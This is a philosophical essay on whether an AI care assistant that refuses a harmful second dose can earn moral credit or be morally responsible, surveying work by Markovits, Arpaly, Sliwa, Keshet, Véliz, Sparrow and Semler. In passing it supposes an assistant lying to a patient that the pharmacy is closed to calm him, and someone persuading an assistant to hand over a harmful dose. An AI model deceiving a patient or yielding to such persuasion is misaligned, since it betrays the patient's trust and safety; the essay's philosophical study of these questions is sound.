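In *Acting for the Right Reasons* (2010), Markovits argues that an act's moral worth depends on whether the agent did it for the reasons that make it right. She rejects the view, often ascribed to Kant, that the agent must do it because it is right. Suppose a nurse refuses to give a patient a second dose, and refusing is right because the dose would harm the patient. If that is also why she refuses, her refusal has moral worth, whether or not she thinks about duty.

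Nomy Arpaly has defended a similar view, and in *Moral Worth* she uses two imaginary women to explain how it differs from its rival. Both have always behaved well, but Deirdre cares about the things that matter morally, such as people's wellbeing and freedom, while Diana cares about doing whatever is right. A clever teacher then convinces both that morality requires something they have always rightly refused to do. Diana starts doing it, but Deirdre still refuses. Philosophers call Deirdre's concern for morality "de re" (about the thing itself) and Diana's "de dicto" (about whatever fits the description "right").

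As Sinhababu (2024) reports in *Moral Worth in Gettier Cases*, Paulina Sliwa holds that a right act has moral worth if and only if it is motivated by both a concern to do what is right, something like Diana's, and knowledge that the act is right. J. J. Cunningham also requires knowledge, but of how to respond to the reasons that make the act right. Requiring knowledge is appealing partly because it excludes luck. A nurse who sincerely wants to do right, but relies on a bizarre moral theory that happens to give the correct answer in this case, seems more lucky than good.

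Huckleberry Finn is the standard test case. On Arpaly's reading, Huck helps Jim escape because he has gradually come to see Jim as a person like himself, although he still believes that helping a slave escape is wrong. Arpaly thinks his act has moral worth, but on Sliwa's account it has none, because Huck doesn't know that he is doing right and isn't trying to. Suppose, similarly, that the nurse's teachers convinced her that a patient's wishes must always come first, and she refuses to give the dose because she cannot bring herself to hurt the patient, even though she believes she is wronging him. Markovits and Arpaly would give her credit for this, and Sliwa would not.

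One might hope to accept both accounts and give credit for either motive. Arpaly argues that this is impossible:

1. If a concern to do right is enough to earn esteem, a person who acts purely from that concern is never to blame, even when she is honestly mistaken about what is right.
2. So honest mistakes about morality excuse people from blame, just as honest mistakes about facts do.
3. Mistakes about facts can also cost people esteem. If Eve gives Sasha poison, believing it to be vitamins, she is not to blame. If she gives him vitamins, believing them to be poison, she deserves no esteem for helping him.
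4. So a person who does right while believing it to be wrong deserves no esteem, and Huck deserves none.

Anyone who gives Huck credit must therefore deny that Diana's motive is enough. A critic could reply that moral mistakes don't work like factual ones, or that moral mistakes are never honest, because they always come from self-deception or culpable carelessness. Arpaly answers the second reply with the example of Kant, who thought masturbation was a grave wrong. She thinks the most likely explanation is that everyone around him believed this and he never heard anyone question it.

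The choice between these accounts matters for the assistant. On Markovits's account, it can deserve credit for refusing without having a concept of rightness, as long as it refuses because of the danger to the patient. *In Praise of Animals* (Borchert and Dewey, 2023) argues that accounts of this kind make some acts of non-human animals praiseworthy. If so, the assistant could hardly be disqualified for lack of sophistication. But if the word "again" triggered its refusal, it deserves no credit, because that word is not what makes refusing right.

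Sliwa's account is more demanding, since the assistant would have to care about doing right and know that refusing is right. It can write that a second dose would be wrong, but this doesn't show that it knows so, or that it refused because it knew. Its moral opinions also come from human writing and from the people who trained it, so one might ask whether they can amount to knowledge.

Sinhababu denies that a person needs moral knowledge to earn credit for acting rightly. In his example, "Texting the Rabbi", two people send a moral question to a wise rabbi. One gets the rabbi's answer. The other gets the same answer from a thief who has stolen the rabbi's phone and is right by chance. Both now have a justified true belief, but only the first has knowledge. Sinhababu thinks they earn exactly the same credit for acting on it. Huang (2025) replies in *Is Moral Knowledge Necessary for Moral Worth?*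 that such cases do not convincingly show that knowledge is unnecessary. If Sinhababu is right, an assistant whose makers gave it correct moral views partly by luck would not lose credit for that reason, so long as it had beliefs and good grounds for them.

Someone could try Arpaly's test on the assistant by persuading it that respect for patients means giving them any drug they ask for. If it then hands over the second dose, it resembles Diana. If it still refuses, it may resemble Deirdre, or it may only be reacting to the word "again". Changing the prescription to make another dose safe would help tell the last two possibilities apart, because Deirdre would then hand it over.

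Credit may also come in degrees. Arpaly considers a teacher who cheers up a sad student by passing on a compliment. The compliment is true, but the teacher would have passed it on even if it were false. If morality includes both benevolence and respect for people's autonomy, the teacher was properly moved only by benevolence, and it seems harsh to give her as little credit as the grocer who wants money. The assistant might similarly respond to the danger of an overdose but not to the value of honesty, so that it would lie to the patient that the pharmacy was closed if that kept him calm. Its refusal could then earn partial credit, if it can earn any.

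None of these accounts measures moral worth by how often an agent acts rightly. Arpaly explicitly denies that a motive has moral worth merely because it regularly leads to right acts.

### From credit to responsibility

Kant's merchant earns no moral credit for his fair prices, but he is still a responsible adult. If he found a way to cheat children without losing business and used it, his neighbours would rightly blame him. He couldn't defend himself by pointing out that his earlier honesty had been selfish too.

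Moral worth and responsibility are different. *About the Groundwork* describes worth as a value that some actions have and others lack. An action can be right without having it. On this reading of Kant, even a wrong action can have it if the agent did it because she mistakenly believed it was her duty. Responsibility concerns what kind of agent someone is, and so whether praise or blame could be appropriate at all. So even if the assistant refused for the wrong reason, or for no reason, it might still be a responsible agent whose refusal that night lacked moral worth.

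The inference needs a premise about capacity. The merchant can understand why it would be wrong to cheat a child, and he could keep his prices fair for that reason even if he never does. The assistant may be unable to refuse a dose for a moral reason under any circumstances. Sanwoolu (2025), in *Kantian Deontology for AI*, makes a similar point with a different grocer, who has avoided inflating his prices for so many years that he now does it automatically. Sanwoolu still counts this as moral conduct, because humans are capable of moral deliberation and autonomy. So acting from habit doesn't disqualify an agent that could also act for moral reasons, and evidence that the assistant reacted to a word on one occasion doesn't show that it can do nothing else.

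Imagine a merchant who can learn which prices lead to complaints but is completely unable to grasp moral considerations, so that "that isn't fair to the child" means to him only that trouble may follow. He could not earn moral credit on any of the accounts above, and he might also have no moral obligations. Bernáth (2021), in *Can Autonomous Agents Without Phenomenal Consciousness Be Morally Responsible?*, holds that something unable to reason morally is exempt from obligations and so cannot be morally responsible. This is plausible for accountability, because it seems to make little sense, and may be somewhat unfair, to demand that someone act on a consideration he cannot grasp.

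The effect on attributability is less clear. If this merchant overcharges a child to make more money, the act expresses what he cares about, and "greedy" seems a fair description of him. "Callous" fits less well, since it suggests that he saw the child's interests and disregarded them. The child's parents could still demand their money back, and a fine could still change his prices. How much he is to blame would also depend on exactly what he lacked. There is a similar dispute about psychopaths, who on one view cannot appreciate moral reasons and on another recognise them but are not moved by them. Someone who knows that he is treating a child unfairly and doesn't care seems more blameworthy than someone who cannot understand that it is unfair.

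The constitutive objection therefore needs evidence that the assistant cannot act for moral reasons. Several philosophers have tried to show that no machine can.

### Whether a machine can act for reasons

Deborah Johnson gave one such argument in 2006. As Behdadi and Munthe set it out, a moral agent must meet four conditions:

1. It causes a physical event with its body.
2. It has an internal state, made up of its own beliefs, desires and other intentional states, that together amount to a reason to act in a certain way.
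3. That internal state directly causes the event.
4. The event has some morally important effect.

Johnson holds that any behaviour can be explained by its causes, but only an action can be explained by the agent's mental states. The nurse keeps the tablets because she wants the patient to be safe and believes another dose would endanger him. Suppose she had decided to keep them, but a fire alarm sent everyone out of the room before she could refuse. The patient would still have gone without the dose, but her good reason for refusing would not have been the cause.

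Johnson argues that computers fail the conditions about mental states and their causal role, so a computer can behave as if it were acting without ever acting. She also argues that whatever a computer does goes back to its designers' intentions, which is a point about where its conduct came from. The four conditions rule out artificial moral agents only when combined with the claim that machines have no beliefs or desires of their own, which critics dispute.

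Duncan Purves, Ryan Jenkins and Bradley Strawser argued in 2015, as part of a case against autonomous weapons, that artificial intelligence cannot act for the right reasons even if it does everything right. They considered two accounts of acting for a reason. On one, a belief and a desire must move the agent. On the other, the agent must take some consideration to be a reason. Both accounts require attitudes that, they argued, artificial intelligence does not have. On their view, it can imitate a soldier who spares a child, but it cannot treat the child's suffering as a reason.

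Purves, Jenkins and Strawser compared an autonomous weapon to a sociopathic soldier. Many people would be uneasy about sending such a soldier to war even if he followed every rule, and the three thought these people should be uneasy about the weapon too. They tied this objection to Markovits's account, on which the weapon could never perform an act with moral worth. They accepted that other considerations could outweigh the objection, for example if the weapons made far fewer mistakes than human soldiers. Their conclusion was about whether to use the weapons. Bernáth goes further and concludes that something unable to reason morally is not responsible for what it does.

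Part of their case assumes a machine whose response is "entirely determined by the list of rules that it is programmed to follow". Nobody writes such a list for a language model's answers, and what the model learns in training may be far more sensitive to circumstances than a list would be. This removes one reason for denying that the model has beliefs or desires, though it doesn't show that the model has them.

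A more general reply is that beliefs and desires are dispositions, or tendencies to behave and reason in certain ways. On this view, the assistant believes that a second dose would harm the patient if it tends to refuse the dose, warn the doctor, answer correctly when asked about the danger, and change its mind when it learns that enough time has passed. It wants the patient to be safe if it tends to do whatever it expects will keep him safe. A machine could have all these tendencies, so it could in principle have the attitudes that Johnson requires, as do Purves, Jenkins and Strawser.

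Semler (2025), in *Moral Agency without Consciousness*, supports part of this reply by arguing that action is one of four capacities for moral agency that do not require experience. For example, Kaitlyn takes her passport to Zurich because she believes that Switzerland is a country, but there is nothing it feels like for her to hold that belief. A popular account likewise defines desire by its role in combining with beliefs to produce action. Semler doesn't infer from this that existing systems have the moral concepts they would need to be moral agents.

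The dispositional reply can take a weaker or a stronger form, depending on which tendencies count. If outward behaviour is enough, Ned Block's machine, which looks up every reply in a table, has beliefs for as long as its table lasts, which many people will find absurd. Functionalists about the mind (a different group from functionalists about moral agency) can avoid this result because they require inner states with the right causal relations to incoming information, other states and behaviour. The table has a separate entry for each conversation and no single state that functions as a belief about the dose in all of them. An assistant with such a state would go a long way towards meeting Johnson's causal condition, since on this view causing behaviour is part of what makes a state a belief. But a defender would need evidence of that state, and the assistant's polite behaviour at the bedside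 would not be enough.

Bernáth thinks this reply misses what Purves, Jenkins and Strawser relied on. On his reading, taking something as a reason involves recognising it in a way that is neither automatic nor programmed, and this is inconceivable without conscious awareness of things like a child's suffering. He allows that an unconscious care robot might follow the rules of good care, but says it would have no idea why they were good rules. If he is right, the argument depends on consciousness, and the missing attitudes were never the main issue. But his demand that recognition not be automatic is questionable. An experienced nurse may see without deliberating that a request is dangerous, and this doesn't show that she has failed to recognise a reason.

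### Sampling and commitment

Joseph Keshet has recently made a more technical argument, directed at the way language models produce text. Most of them use a design called the transformer. It gives a numerical score to each "token" (a word or part of a word) that might come next, and a standard formula turns the scores into probabilities. If token *i* has score *zᵢ*, its probability is

*pᵢ* = exp(*zᵢ*/*T*) / Σⱼ exp(*zⱼ*/*T*),

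where the sum covers all the candidate tokens and *T*, the "temperature", controls how strongly the model favours high scores. Suppose that the assistant has written "You should" and that only two words could follow, "wait" with a score of 2 and "take" with a score of 0. At a temperature of 1, "wait" has a probability of about 88%. This rises to 98% at a temperature of 0.5 and falls to 73% at a temperature of 2. The program then draws a word at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the text and repeats the process.

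Keshet (2026), in *Why Sampling Is Not Choosing*, argues that a random draw of this kind is not a choice. It can make the same question produce different answers on different nights, but nobody weighs the alternatives or commits to one of them at that step. This seems right, but it doesn't settle much. The program could always take the token with the highest score, as some systems do, and then there would be no draw at all. Keshet would still deny that the model had chosen. And if the model does weigh the patient's safety, it does so while computing the scores, before the draw takes place. The rest of the argument therefore matters more:

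1. Moral responsibility requires an agent that can bear commitments.
2. Bearing commitments requires states that mean something to the agent itself, and an ability to regard its actions as its own.
3. Agency of this kind is the form of free will that matters for responsibility.
4. Transformer-based systems have neither such states nor such an ability.
5. So they are not appropriate subjects of moral responsibility.

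The conclusion follows without the premise about free will. The premise about commitments fits Kant's merchant well, because a selfish policy is still a commitment and he can be asked to defend it. Keshet contrasts a person who deliberately deceives someone with a person who causes harm during an epileptic seizure. Only the deceiver's act expresses a commitment, however bad. The premise requires only that a person be able to bear commitments. A careless nurse is therefore not a counterexample, because she has that ability even though she commits herself to nothing by forgetting to check the chart.

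A functionalist will resist the demand that an agent's states mean something to the agent itself, a property Keshet calls "intrinsic intentionality". He illustrates it by comparing a thermometer with someone who thinks she sees a dog in a yard. If there is no dog, the person is mistaken. If the thermometer shows the wrong temperature, it has malfunctioned but is not mistaken, because its reading has meaning only for the people who use it. A functionalist can say that the person's thought has meaning for her because it leads her to expect barking, keep her cat indoors and change her mind if the dog turns out to be a statue. A complex machine might have states that work in the same way. Keshet replies that matching inputs and outputs doesn't make a system's states meaningful to it. That is a good reply to someone who looks only at behaviour, but a functionalist who also requires the right inner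 organisation can fairly ask what else is missing.

The claim that transformers lack these states is also open to dispute. Keshet points out that their training rewards them for predicting the next token and doesn't test for truth or understanding. But the reward doesn't determine what a system learns in order to earn it, as the Go-playing programs showed. Keshet's description of training is also incomplete. He writes that models learn from human text and that sampling plays no part until training is over, but developers now also use reinforcement learning, in which a model samples its own answers and developers adjust it according to how well those answers score. This may not give a model commitments, but it means we can't tell what current models lack from a description of text prediction alone.

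Some of Keshet's evidence concerns behaviour. A model may say in one conversation that people ought to keep their promises and justify breaking them in another, without being able to reconcile the two views or treat either as binding. This is a serious limitation if it is permanent. On the ward, an assistant might tell a patient that it will check on him in an hour and then act as if it had never said so. But people can test for this, and a system with a lasting memory might keep its word, or apologise and explain when it did not. Keshet could answer that such a system would still only be simulating a commitment, but then his argument does not need the evidence about broken promises and depends on the disputed claim about meaning.

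### Maxims without a moral agent

Sanwoolu agrees that current systems are not moral agents, but thinks they can still use Kant's method. Kant held that people should act only on maxims they could will as universal laws. A merchant considering lying to his customers would ask whether he could will that everyone lie when it suited them. Sanwoolu proposes that a language model could formulate a maxim for a situation, test it in this way and let the result guide its actions. It would simulate Kantian deliberation without acting from duty. In a University of Kansas article, *AI can imitate morality without actually possessing it*, she compares such systems to children, who can copy honest behaviour before they are fully formed moral agents.

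Kant's test needs a well-chosen maxim, and critics complain that his theory doesn't explain how to choose one. "Keep your promises", for example, is too simple a maxim if the promise was made under threat. Humans use practical judgement to notice such details, and Sanwoolu argues that self-attention plays the same role in transformers. Self-attention lets a model weigh each word in a text against the others, so it can distinguish the meaning of "lies" in "Speak no lies" from its meaning in "He lies down".

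As an illustration, Sanwoolu asked Gemini, Google's language model, to apply Kant's test to Harry, who baked bread in an inefficient oven. Gemini suggested that Harry's maxim was to use the oven even though it wasted energy, and rejected this maxim because resources would run out if everyone wasted them. When she asked for other maxims, it offered one in which Harry used the oven because he could not afford a better oven. Sanwoolu takes this as a sign of sensitivity to a morally relevant fact. She also notes that Gemini argued mainly from consequences, whereas a Kantian would ask whether Harry could will the maxim universally without contradicting himself.

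Working out which meaning of "lies" fits a sentence is very different from seeing which facts about a patient matter morally, so the comparison with practical judgement needs better evidence. Gemini's answers about the oven are somewhat better evidence, but they come from a single conversation with an older model. Sanwoolu's denial of moral agency depends on a separate premise, that a moral agent must have Kant's kind of autonomy and give the moral law to itself. Someone who holds Markovits's account of moral worth, or a dispositional view of belief and desire, has no obvious reason to accept that premise.

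A Kantian could object that Gemini never formed a maxim of its own, because it only wrote about principles Harry might have acted on. Similarly, the care assistant could write "I will not give a drug that would harm the patient" and find that everyone could follow this rule, but the rule would be its maxim only if it governed what the assistant did.

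## Consciousness, moral feeling and the capacity to be blamed

Suppose a rule against harmful doses really governs the assistant's behaviour. It refuses them no matter how the patient words his request, and it gives him another dose once that is safe. Some philosophers would still deny that it is responsible for anything, because it feels nothing when it refuses and would feel nothing if its mistake killed him.

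### Moral zombies

Véliz (2021), in *Moral zombies*, imagines creatures that act just as people do but have no experiences. A moral zombie gives to charity, protects strangers from injustice, betrays its friends and insults its neighbours. It feels no empathy, guilt or shame, and saving a life would not make it glad. Véliz thinks algorithms already resemble moral zombies in some respects, since they have no experiences but make decisions that people used to make, such as whom to hire.

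Véliz accepts that we can conceive of such creatures and that they could do great good or harm, but a hurricane can do harm too. She denies that we can coherently think of them as moral agents. Her argument runs roughly as follows:

1. A moral agent is accountable. It can recognise other people's moral claims, guide its conduct by them, and answer for ignoring them.
2. To treat someone's claim as a moral reason, an agent must understand what harm is like for the person who suffers it, and must care about it.
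3. Only a being that has felt pleasure and pain can understand this, and only a being with feelings can care about anything.
4. Moral zombies and algorithms feel nothing.
5. So they cannot act for moral reasons, and they are neither moral agents nor morally responsible.

The first premise conflicts with Floridi and Sanders's view that something can be a moral agent without being responsible. Véliz replies that morality is a matter of evaluation, so identifying something as a moral agent already means treating it as open to praise and blame. The dispute is largely about the term "moral agent", because Floridi and Sanders agree that responsibility requires more than causing good or evil.

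Véliz illustrates the second premise with a woman who asks a zombie to stop standing on her foot because it hurts. The zombie steps back, but Véliz doubts that it is responding to the woman's reason, since it has never felt pain. She follows David Hume, who held that beliefs cannot move anyone to act morally without some feeling or passion. In a machine that feels nothing, she writes, "values" would be items on a list, perhaps with numbers for their importance.

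The third premise requires only that an agent have some sense of what pleasure and pain are like, a capacity Véliz calls sentience. The agent need not have felt the particular pain in question, so someone who has never given birth can sympathise with a woman in labour. Sentience is narrower than phenomenal consciousness, since a being that saw colours but never enjoyed or minded anything would be conscious but not sentient.

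Véliz admits she cannot prove that algorithms feel nothing, but she says the same of rocks and places the burden of proof on anyone who thinks algorithms are sentient.

Some of her supporting points apply only to certain kinds of software. She writes that people can only programme an algorithm, not persuade it with good reasons. But a message explaining that the doctor has changed the prescription can change what the assistant does, without any new programming. She also argues that machines follow proxies for moral reasons, so a program designed to avoid making people cry would refuse to vaccinate children. This objection is about behaviour, so it doesn't apply to a moral zombie, which behaves exactly as we do and would vaccinate the children. The case against the zombie therefore depends entirely on the claims about feeling.

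### Understanding harm and suffering blame

Véliz also appeals to sentience when she discusses punishing robots. Locking a robot in a cell would be "mere staging", she argues, because losing freedom can punish only a being that values it. This argument concerns what people can do to a robot, whereas her main argument concerns what a robot can understand. Bernáth distinguishes the first, an argument from moral blame, from the second, an argument from moral reasons.

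An agent could pass one of these tests and fail the other. If a brain injury left the nurse unable to suffer but still able to understand why overdoses are bad, she could grasp moral reasons, but nobody could make her suffer for ignoring them. A dog is the opposite case, since a scolding may distress it even though it probably doesn't understand that it has done wrong.

The argument about punishment comes from Sparrow (2007), in *Killer robots*. He asked who would be responsible if an autonomous weapon committed a war crime, and considered whether it could be the weapon itself. He reasoned as follows:

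1. To hold an agent morally responsible is to treat it as a proper object of praise or blame, and so of reward or punishment.
2. This makes sense only if it is possible to punish the agent.
3. Nothing counts as punishment unless it makes the agent suffer.
4. The machine cannot suffer in a way that people would find morally compelling.
5. So the machine cannot be morally responsible.

Sparrow considers whether an army could punish a machine by docking its wages, locking it up, sending shocks through the electrodes that detect damage, or destroying it. These measures might even frustrate internal states that work like desires, but he doubts that this would be enough. If a victim's grieving relative asked whether the machine had suffered sufficiently, saying that its gears lacked oil or that it hadn't been able to play chess online would not answer the question.

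Sparrow holds that the machine's suffering would have to be the kind that could move people to sympathy or remorse. If they punished the machine and later learned it was innocent, they would have to feel that they had seriously wronged it and owed it recompense. Such a machine would be a moral person, so an army would gain nothing morally by sending it to die in a soldier's place.

Bernáth extends the argument from punishment to blame, which he regards as a mild form of punishment or as closely tied to a readiness to punish. He thinks we blame people to change their behaviour by making them feel guilt or shame. Someone you blame might reply that your anger is justified, that they should have acted differently, and that they will do better, yet feel nothing. Bernáth thinks you would then wonder whether blaming them had any point, since an explanation would have been enough. If what they did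 was evil, you would still be angry and would want them to feel worse.

That last reaction complicates his argument, because if the anger is still justified, the wrongdoer seems responsible even though blame produced no guilt. Bernáth can reply that his account requires only that appropriate blame be possible in principle, and that a human wrongdoer could presumably have felt guilty. Appropriate blame would not be possible even in principle for an assistant with no capacity for guilt.

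Sparrow's first premise is also doubtful. People respond to wrongdoing in many ways that don't depend on making anyone suffer. After a fatal dose, the ward manager could demand an explanation from the assistant, require it to change how it works, and stop trusting it with drugs. An agent that can give a truthful answer and act on criticism meets some of the requirements of accountability, even if no sanction could hurt it. Sparrow's argument has even less force against attributability, because someone can judge that a lie expressed the liar's character without wanting the liar to suffer.

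### Moral agency without experience

Semler imagines philosophers helping engineers to build a robot that is a moral agent, when they cannot make it conscious. She argues that they could still give it the four capacities that moral agency requires, which are action, moral concepts, responsiveness to moral reasons, and moral understanding.

Semler thinks an agent can act without conscious experience because beliefs and desires need not feel like anything, as with Kaitlyn's belief about Switzerland. She adds that an intention is largely a plan, and having a plan need not feel like anything either.

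Semler thinks an agent has a moral concept if it can use the concept accurately and in sophisticated ways. Pain is a difficult case, because a being that has never felt pain lacks part of the concept. But she argues that when people think about someone else's pain, they use a concept that doesn't depend on feeling it themselves. An unconscious agent could know what causes pain, that people in pain want it to stop, and how it affects their behaviour. She thinks this would be enough for the agent to know what it owes them.

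The philosopher Raffaele Rodogno disagrees and compares a person without moral emotions to a blind woman who identifies colours with a device that measures light. In his view, she could not grasp why certain colours make people calm or happy, because those connections depend on how the colours look. Semler replies that the woman could learn that blue calms people and even the neural explanation for it. It would be strange to say that she had no concept of blue just because she had never seen it.

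On Semler's account, being responsive to moral reasons means noticing morally relevant facts, treating them as counting for or against an act, and changing what one does when the facts change. Aleks, for example, can take a quick route home that would injure a bystander, or a slower one that would injure nobody. He might notice the bystander without counting the injury as a reason to take the slower route. Someone else might know that pain counts against an act but be bad at recognising pain in people's faces.

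None of the three parts obviously requires feeling. The nurse can learn from a chart that a patient is in pain, give this weight in deciding what to do, and decide differently if the chart turns out to be wrong. Véliz holds that an agent can respond to a reason only if it can feel the reason's pull. Semler agrees that people often feel this pull, but denies that reasons can guide them only in this way. Feelings such as fear and frustration also lead people astray, and sometimes doing the right thing means resisting the reason that feels strongest.

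Semler borrows a list of the abilities involved in moral understanding from the philosopher Alison Hills. They include following an explanation of why something is wrong, giving one in your own words, and reaching the right conclusion about a similar but different case. On the ward, this might mean realising that a second dose is dangerous because the first is still working, and then refusing a differently named drug with the same ingredient. These are reasoning abilities, and Semler sees nothing in them that requires experience.

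Véliz could answer that a reasoner needs at least some experience of pain to understand why any of this matters. Semler thinks such experience helps less than people suppose. Mel has felt sad, but this alone doesn't let her understand depression, and a depressed person might reasonably object if she claimed it did. People who have never been refugees can understand why being a refugee matters morally. We can also understand why it is wrong to make an octopus suffer, although we can't imagine what its suffering is like.

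But everyone in these examples has felt something. Someone who has been in pain may draw on that experience when thinking about an octopus, however different the octopus's pain is. Semler admits that her examples do not rule this out, and that her claim is partly speculative because no existing being has moral understanding without consciousness. She asks her opponents to explain why knowing that pain is bad isn't enough, and how having felt some pain could make the difference.

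One can test the demand for experience by putting a person in a position a little like the machine's. Suppose visitors from another planet suffer from "glim", which no human can feel or imagine. They tell the nurse what causes it, how long it lasts, and that they would give up almost anything to avoid it. If she then caused it for fun, she would surely be to blame, though she had no idea what it felt like.

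Véliz could reply that the nurse understands glim by comparing it with her own pain. Perhaps she does, but she doesn't need to know how similar they are, only how much the visitors mind glim, which they have told her. The example therefore makes it harder to insist that someone must have felt a particular kind of suffering to treat it as a moral reason. It doesn't settle whether a being that had never minded anything could use the same information in that way.

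The claim that an unfeeling being cannot care seems weaker. Most philosophers reject the view that people do good only for the pleasure it brings them, so there must be other motives. Semler argues that if desires can exist without feelings, an unconscious agent could want other people to do well. It might even have fewer selfish desires than a person, since it would get no enjoyment from satisfying them. A critic who insists that caring about someone takes more than wanting them to do well should explain what is missing apart from the feeling.

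Semler doesn't think engineers have built such an agent yet. In her doctoral thesis, *On Artificial Moral Agency* (January 2025), she argues that existing AI systems, including language models, have no beliefs or desires and so cannot act intentionally. Where her argument depends on the abilities of models at the time, it needs checking against newer ones.

### What remains of the argument from punishment

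Semler's reply seriously challenges the claim that an agent must feel in order to understand moral reasons. It is much less effective against Sparrow, as Semler recognises. She says that views focused on retribution concern a different aspect of morality, for which consciousness is important.

In the thesis, Semler separates whether an agent is responsible from how others may hold it responsible. She imagines an oil spill caused by the way a company is organised, with no single person at fault. Gunnar Björnsson and Kendy Hess have argued that a company can have a working equivalent of guilt, because it can accept responsibility, direct its anger inward, compensate the victims and reform itself. Semler agrees that this gives people much of what they want, but they also want someone to feel bad about the spill, which the company cannot do.

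John Danaher uses the term "retribution gap" for cases in which people want retribution for something a robot did, but the robot is not a suitable target. Semler concludes that unconscious agents should not fill roles in which this kind of blame matters. She would accept one as a car mechanic, because a customer it unfairly put at the back of the queue could settle for compensation. A military commander should be human, in her view, partly because soldiers need a shared trust and feeling that an unconscious agent could not return. In *Moral Agents Unlike Us* (2025), she adds that preferring a human in such roles is not necessarily prejudice in favour of our own species.

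Semler also accepts a surprising consequence of his view: if an unconscious agent has no welfare or rights, nobody could wrong it, so people could punish it in advance or for something it had not done, if this produced better results. Sparrow could fairly say that this is no longer punishment, since punishing an innocent agent is supposed to be a serious wrong to that agent. Reprogramming an assistant that had killed a patient would be much like repairing a lift. Semler can still say that the assistant is responsible, which would affect what people could truthfully think and say about it, but its guilt or innocence would not affect what they were permitted to do to it.

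### What psychopaths know

Psychopathy is a useful human test case because psychopaths lack much ordinary moral feeling but often have normal or high intelligence. They typically show little guilt, remorse or sympathy for people they have hurt. They still feel pain, so they are not moral zombies.

Véliz uses psychopaths to argue that intelligence alone doesn't produce moral agency. They can report what other people think is wrong, she writes, but have no moral convictions of their own. Psychopaths are sentient and still lack moral agency, which Véliz explains by arguing that sentience is necessary but not sufficient. An agent may also need emotions such as guilt and compassion, which are impossible without sentience. She adds that psychopaths who tolerate pain better tend to be more callous, which suggests that the two may be connected.

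In 1995 the psychologist James Blair tested whether psychopaths understand moral rules, using a task developed for children. Children as young as three say that talking in class would be acceptable if the teacher allowed it, but that hitting someone would not. They seem to grasp that only some rules depend on authority. According to *Morality, Risk-Taking and Psychopathic Tendencies*, Blair's participants were patients in psychiatric hospitals who were legally classed as having psychopathic disorder. The sample was small, and the patients did not reliably make the distinction.

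Blair's explanation was that psychopaths do not empathise with victims, and so do not see that suffering counts against an act even when the rules allow it. But Levy (2013) points out in *Psychopaths and blame* that the patients made the opposite mistake to the one we would then expect. If they saw hitting as merely against the rules, they should have said that it would be fine with permission. Instead, they tended to say that even talking in class would be wrong no matter who allowed it. Blair suggested that the patients were trying to seem reformed in order to be released sooner. It is also possible that they regarded every rule as a moral one.

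Aharoni, Sinnott-Armstrong and Kiehl (2012), in *Can psychopathic offenders discern moral wrongs?*, changed the task to remove the incentive to condemn everything. They tested 109 prisoners with varying degrees of psychopathy, along with healthy people outside prison. They told the participants that half of the listed acts were wrong regardless of the rules, and asked them to say which. The prisoners' total psychopathy scores did not predict how well they did, but IQ and some components of the psychopathy score helped to explain their results. The researchers concluded that there was not enough evidence to infer that psychopaths cannot know what is morally wrong.

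Failing to find a deficit doesn't show that there isn't one. Levy notes that the component of the psychopathy score that measures emotional traits did predict worse performance. He also thinks the new format changed the question, because prisoners no longer had to say whether they themselves thought an act was wrong regardless of the rules. They could succeed by predicting what most people would think, just as an anthropologist can learn which acts a community condemns without agreeing that they are wrong.

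People's own moral judgements can be studied separately from their beliefs about what society accepts. *Beyond Trolleyology* (2024) describes a study in which some American online workers judged whether they personally found the acts in a set of moral dilemmas acceptable, while others judged whether society would. The results suggested that people with stronger psychopathic traits differ from others both in their own standards and in their understanding of society's.

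Levy's criticism would be even more serious if the assistant took the same test, because learning to predict what people write prepares it well to guess what most people think about hitting and talking in class. So a perfect score would not show that the assistant regarded suffering as a reason.

The task is also an imperfect test of moral knowledge. Boxers can permit others to hit them, although the rule against hitting is a moral one. And someone who thinks morality consists of God's commands believes all of it depends on an authority.

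### Why philosophers disagree about blaming psychopaths

Philosophers also differ about what a psychopath would have to understand to be responsible, so better experiments would not end the disagreement. If responsibility requires seeing other people's suffering as a reason in its own right, psychopaths who cannot do so have an excuse. Some philosophers extend the excuse to breaches of convention. Jumping a queue is wrong largely because other people have planned around the queue, and someone who cannot see why other people matter may also fail to understand this.

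Other philosophers set a lower standard. They think a psychopath might learn morality as a system of rules or virtues, or might be responsible because he knows that other people forbid what he is doing. Semler also mentions the possibility that psychopaths understand morality well enough and are just bad moral agents. If they aren't moral agents, that may be because they govern their own conduct poorly, not because they lack empathy.

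Philosophers who base blame on the attitudes an act expresses can reach an even harsher verdict. A man who hurts someone and doesn't care shows complete disregard for that person, so his lack of concern is a reason to blame him. This seems right for attributability.

Levy replies that a psychopath's disregard may express less than it seems to. What an act expresses depends partly on what the agent was able to intend, and someone who doesn't appreciate what distress is cannot intend it as fully as other people can. Levy also argues that psychopaths are poor at "mental time travel", which involves imagining oneself in the past and future. He thinks they therefore lack a full grasp of what it is to be a person, and that their violence expresses at most what an ordinary person expresses by harming an animal. In his view, this excuses them from much, though not necessarily all, of the blame.

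Feeling no concern would not by itself make the assistant guilty of disregard, since a lift feels no concern either and isn't guilty of it. The assistant would have to recognise a patient's interests and give them too little weight. If Semler is right, this requires more than being able to name those interests, but it doesn't require feeling.

Psychopaths also create a problem for Bernáth, but not for Sparrow. A psychopath can suffer in prison, so Sparrow's argument gives no reason to exempt him. But if the purpose of blame is to produce guilt and shame, a man who can feel neither seems as poor a target as the assistant. Anyone who still thinks it makes sense to blame him must give blame some other purpose. If that purpose is to make him suffer, the assistant remains exempt, but if it is to protest against what he did, the assistant might be a suitable target too.

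### The appearance of emotion

In 2010 Mark Coeckelbergh compared robots that follow moral rules without emotions to psychopaths, and argued that such robots would be dangerous. But he suggested that it might be enough for robots to learn to create the appearance of emotion, without having real feelings, because human morality depends on appearances too.

A psychopath who imitates concern makes this suggestion harder to accept. A psychopathic nurse, for example, might learn when to lower his voice and when to hold a patient's hand, and do both to get at his patients' savings. Everyone thinks he is kind until his colleagues discover the thefts and conclude that he never was. They had taken his manner as evidence of concern, and they now think it misled them.

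Coeckelbergh could reply that the colleagues found him out through further appearances, such as his bank statements, and that nobody would ever have grounds to reject a perfect imitation. But people may know something about a machine before they see how it behaves. As Semler argues, we can rely on other people's expressions because we already know that humans have feelings, and we can't assume the same of machines. She imagines a couple, Bert and Ernie, in which Bert acts lovingly but feels nothing. If Ernie learned the truth, he would change his mind about the relationship, even if Bert's behaviour stayed the same.

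The assistant compares well with the thieving nurse in one respect. The nurse fakes concern to hide an aim that would harm his patients. An assistant could speak gently without any such aim, and its manner need not deceive anyone if the hospital told patients that the assistant probably felt nothing.

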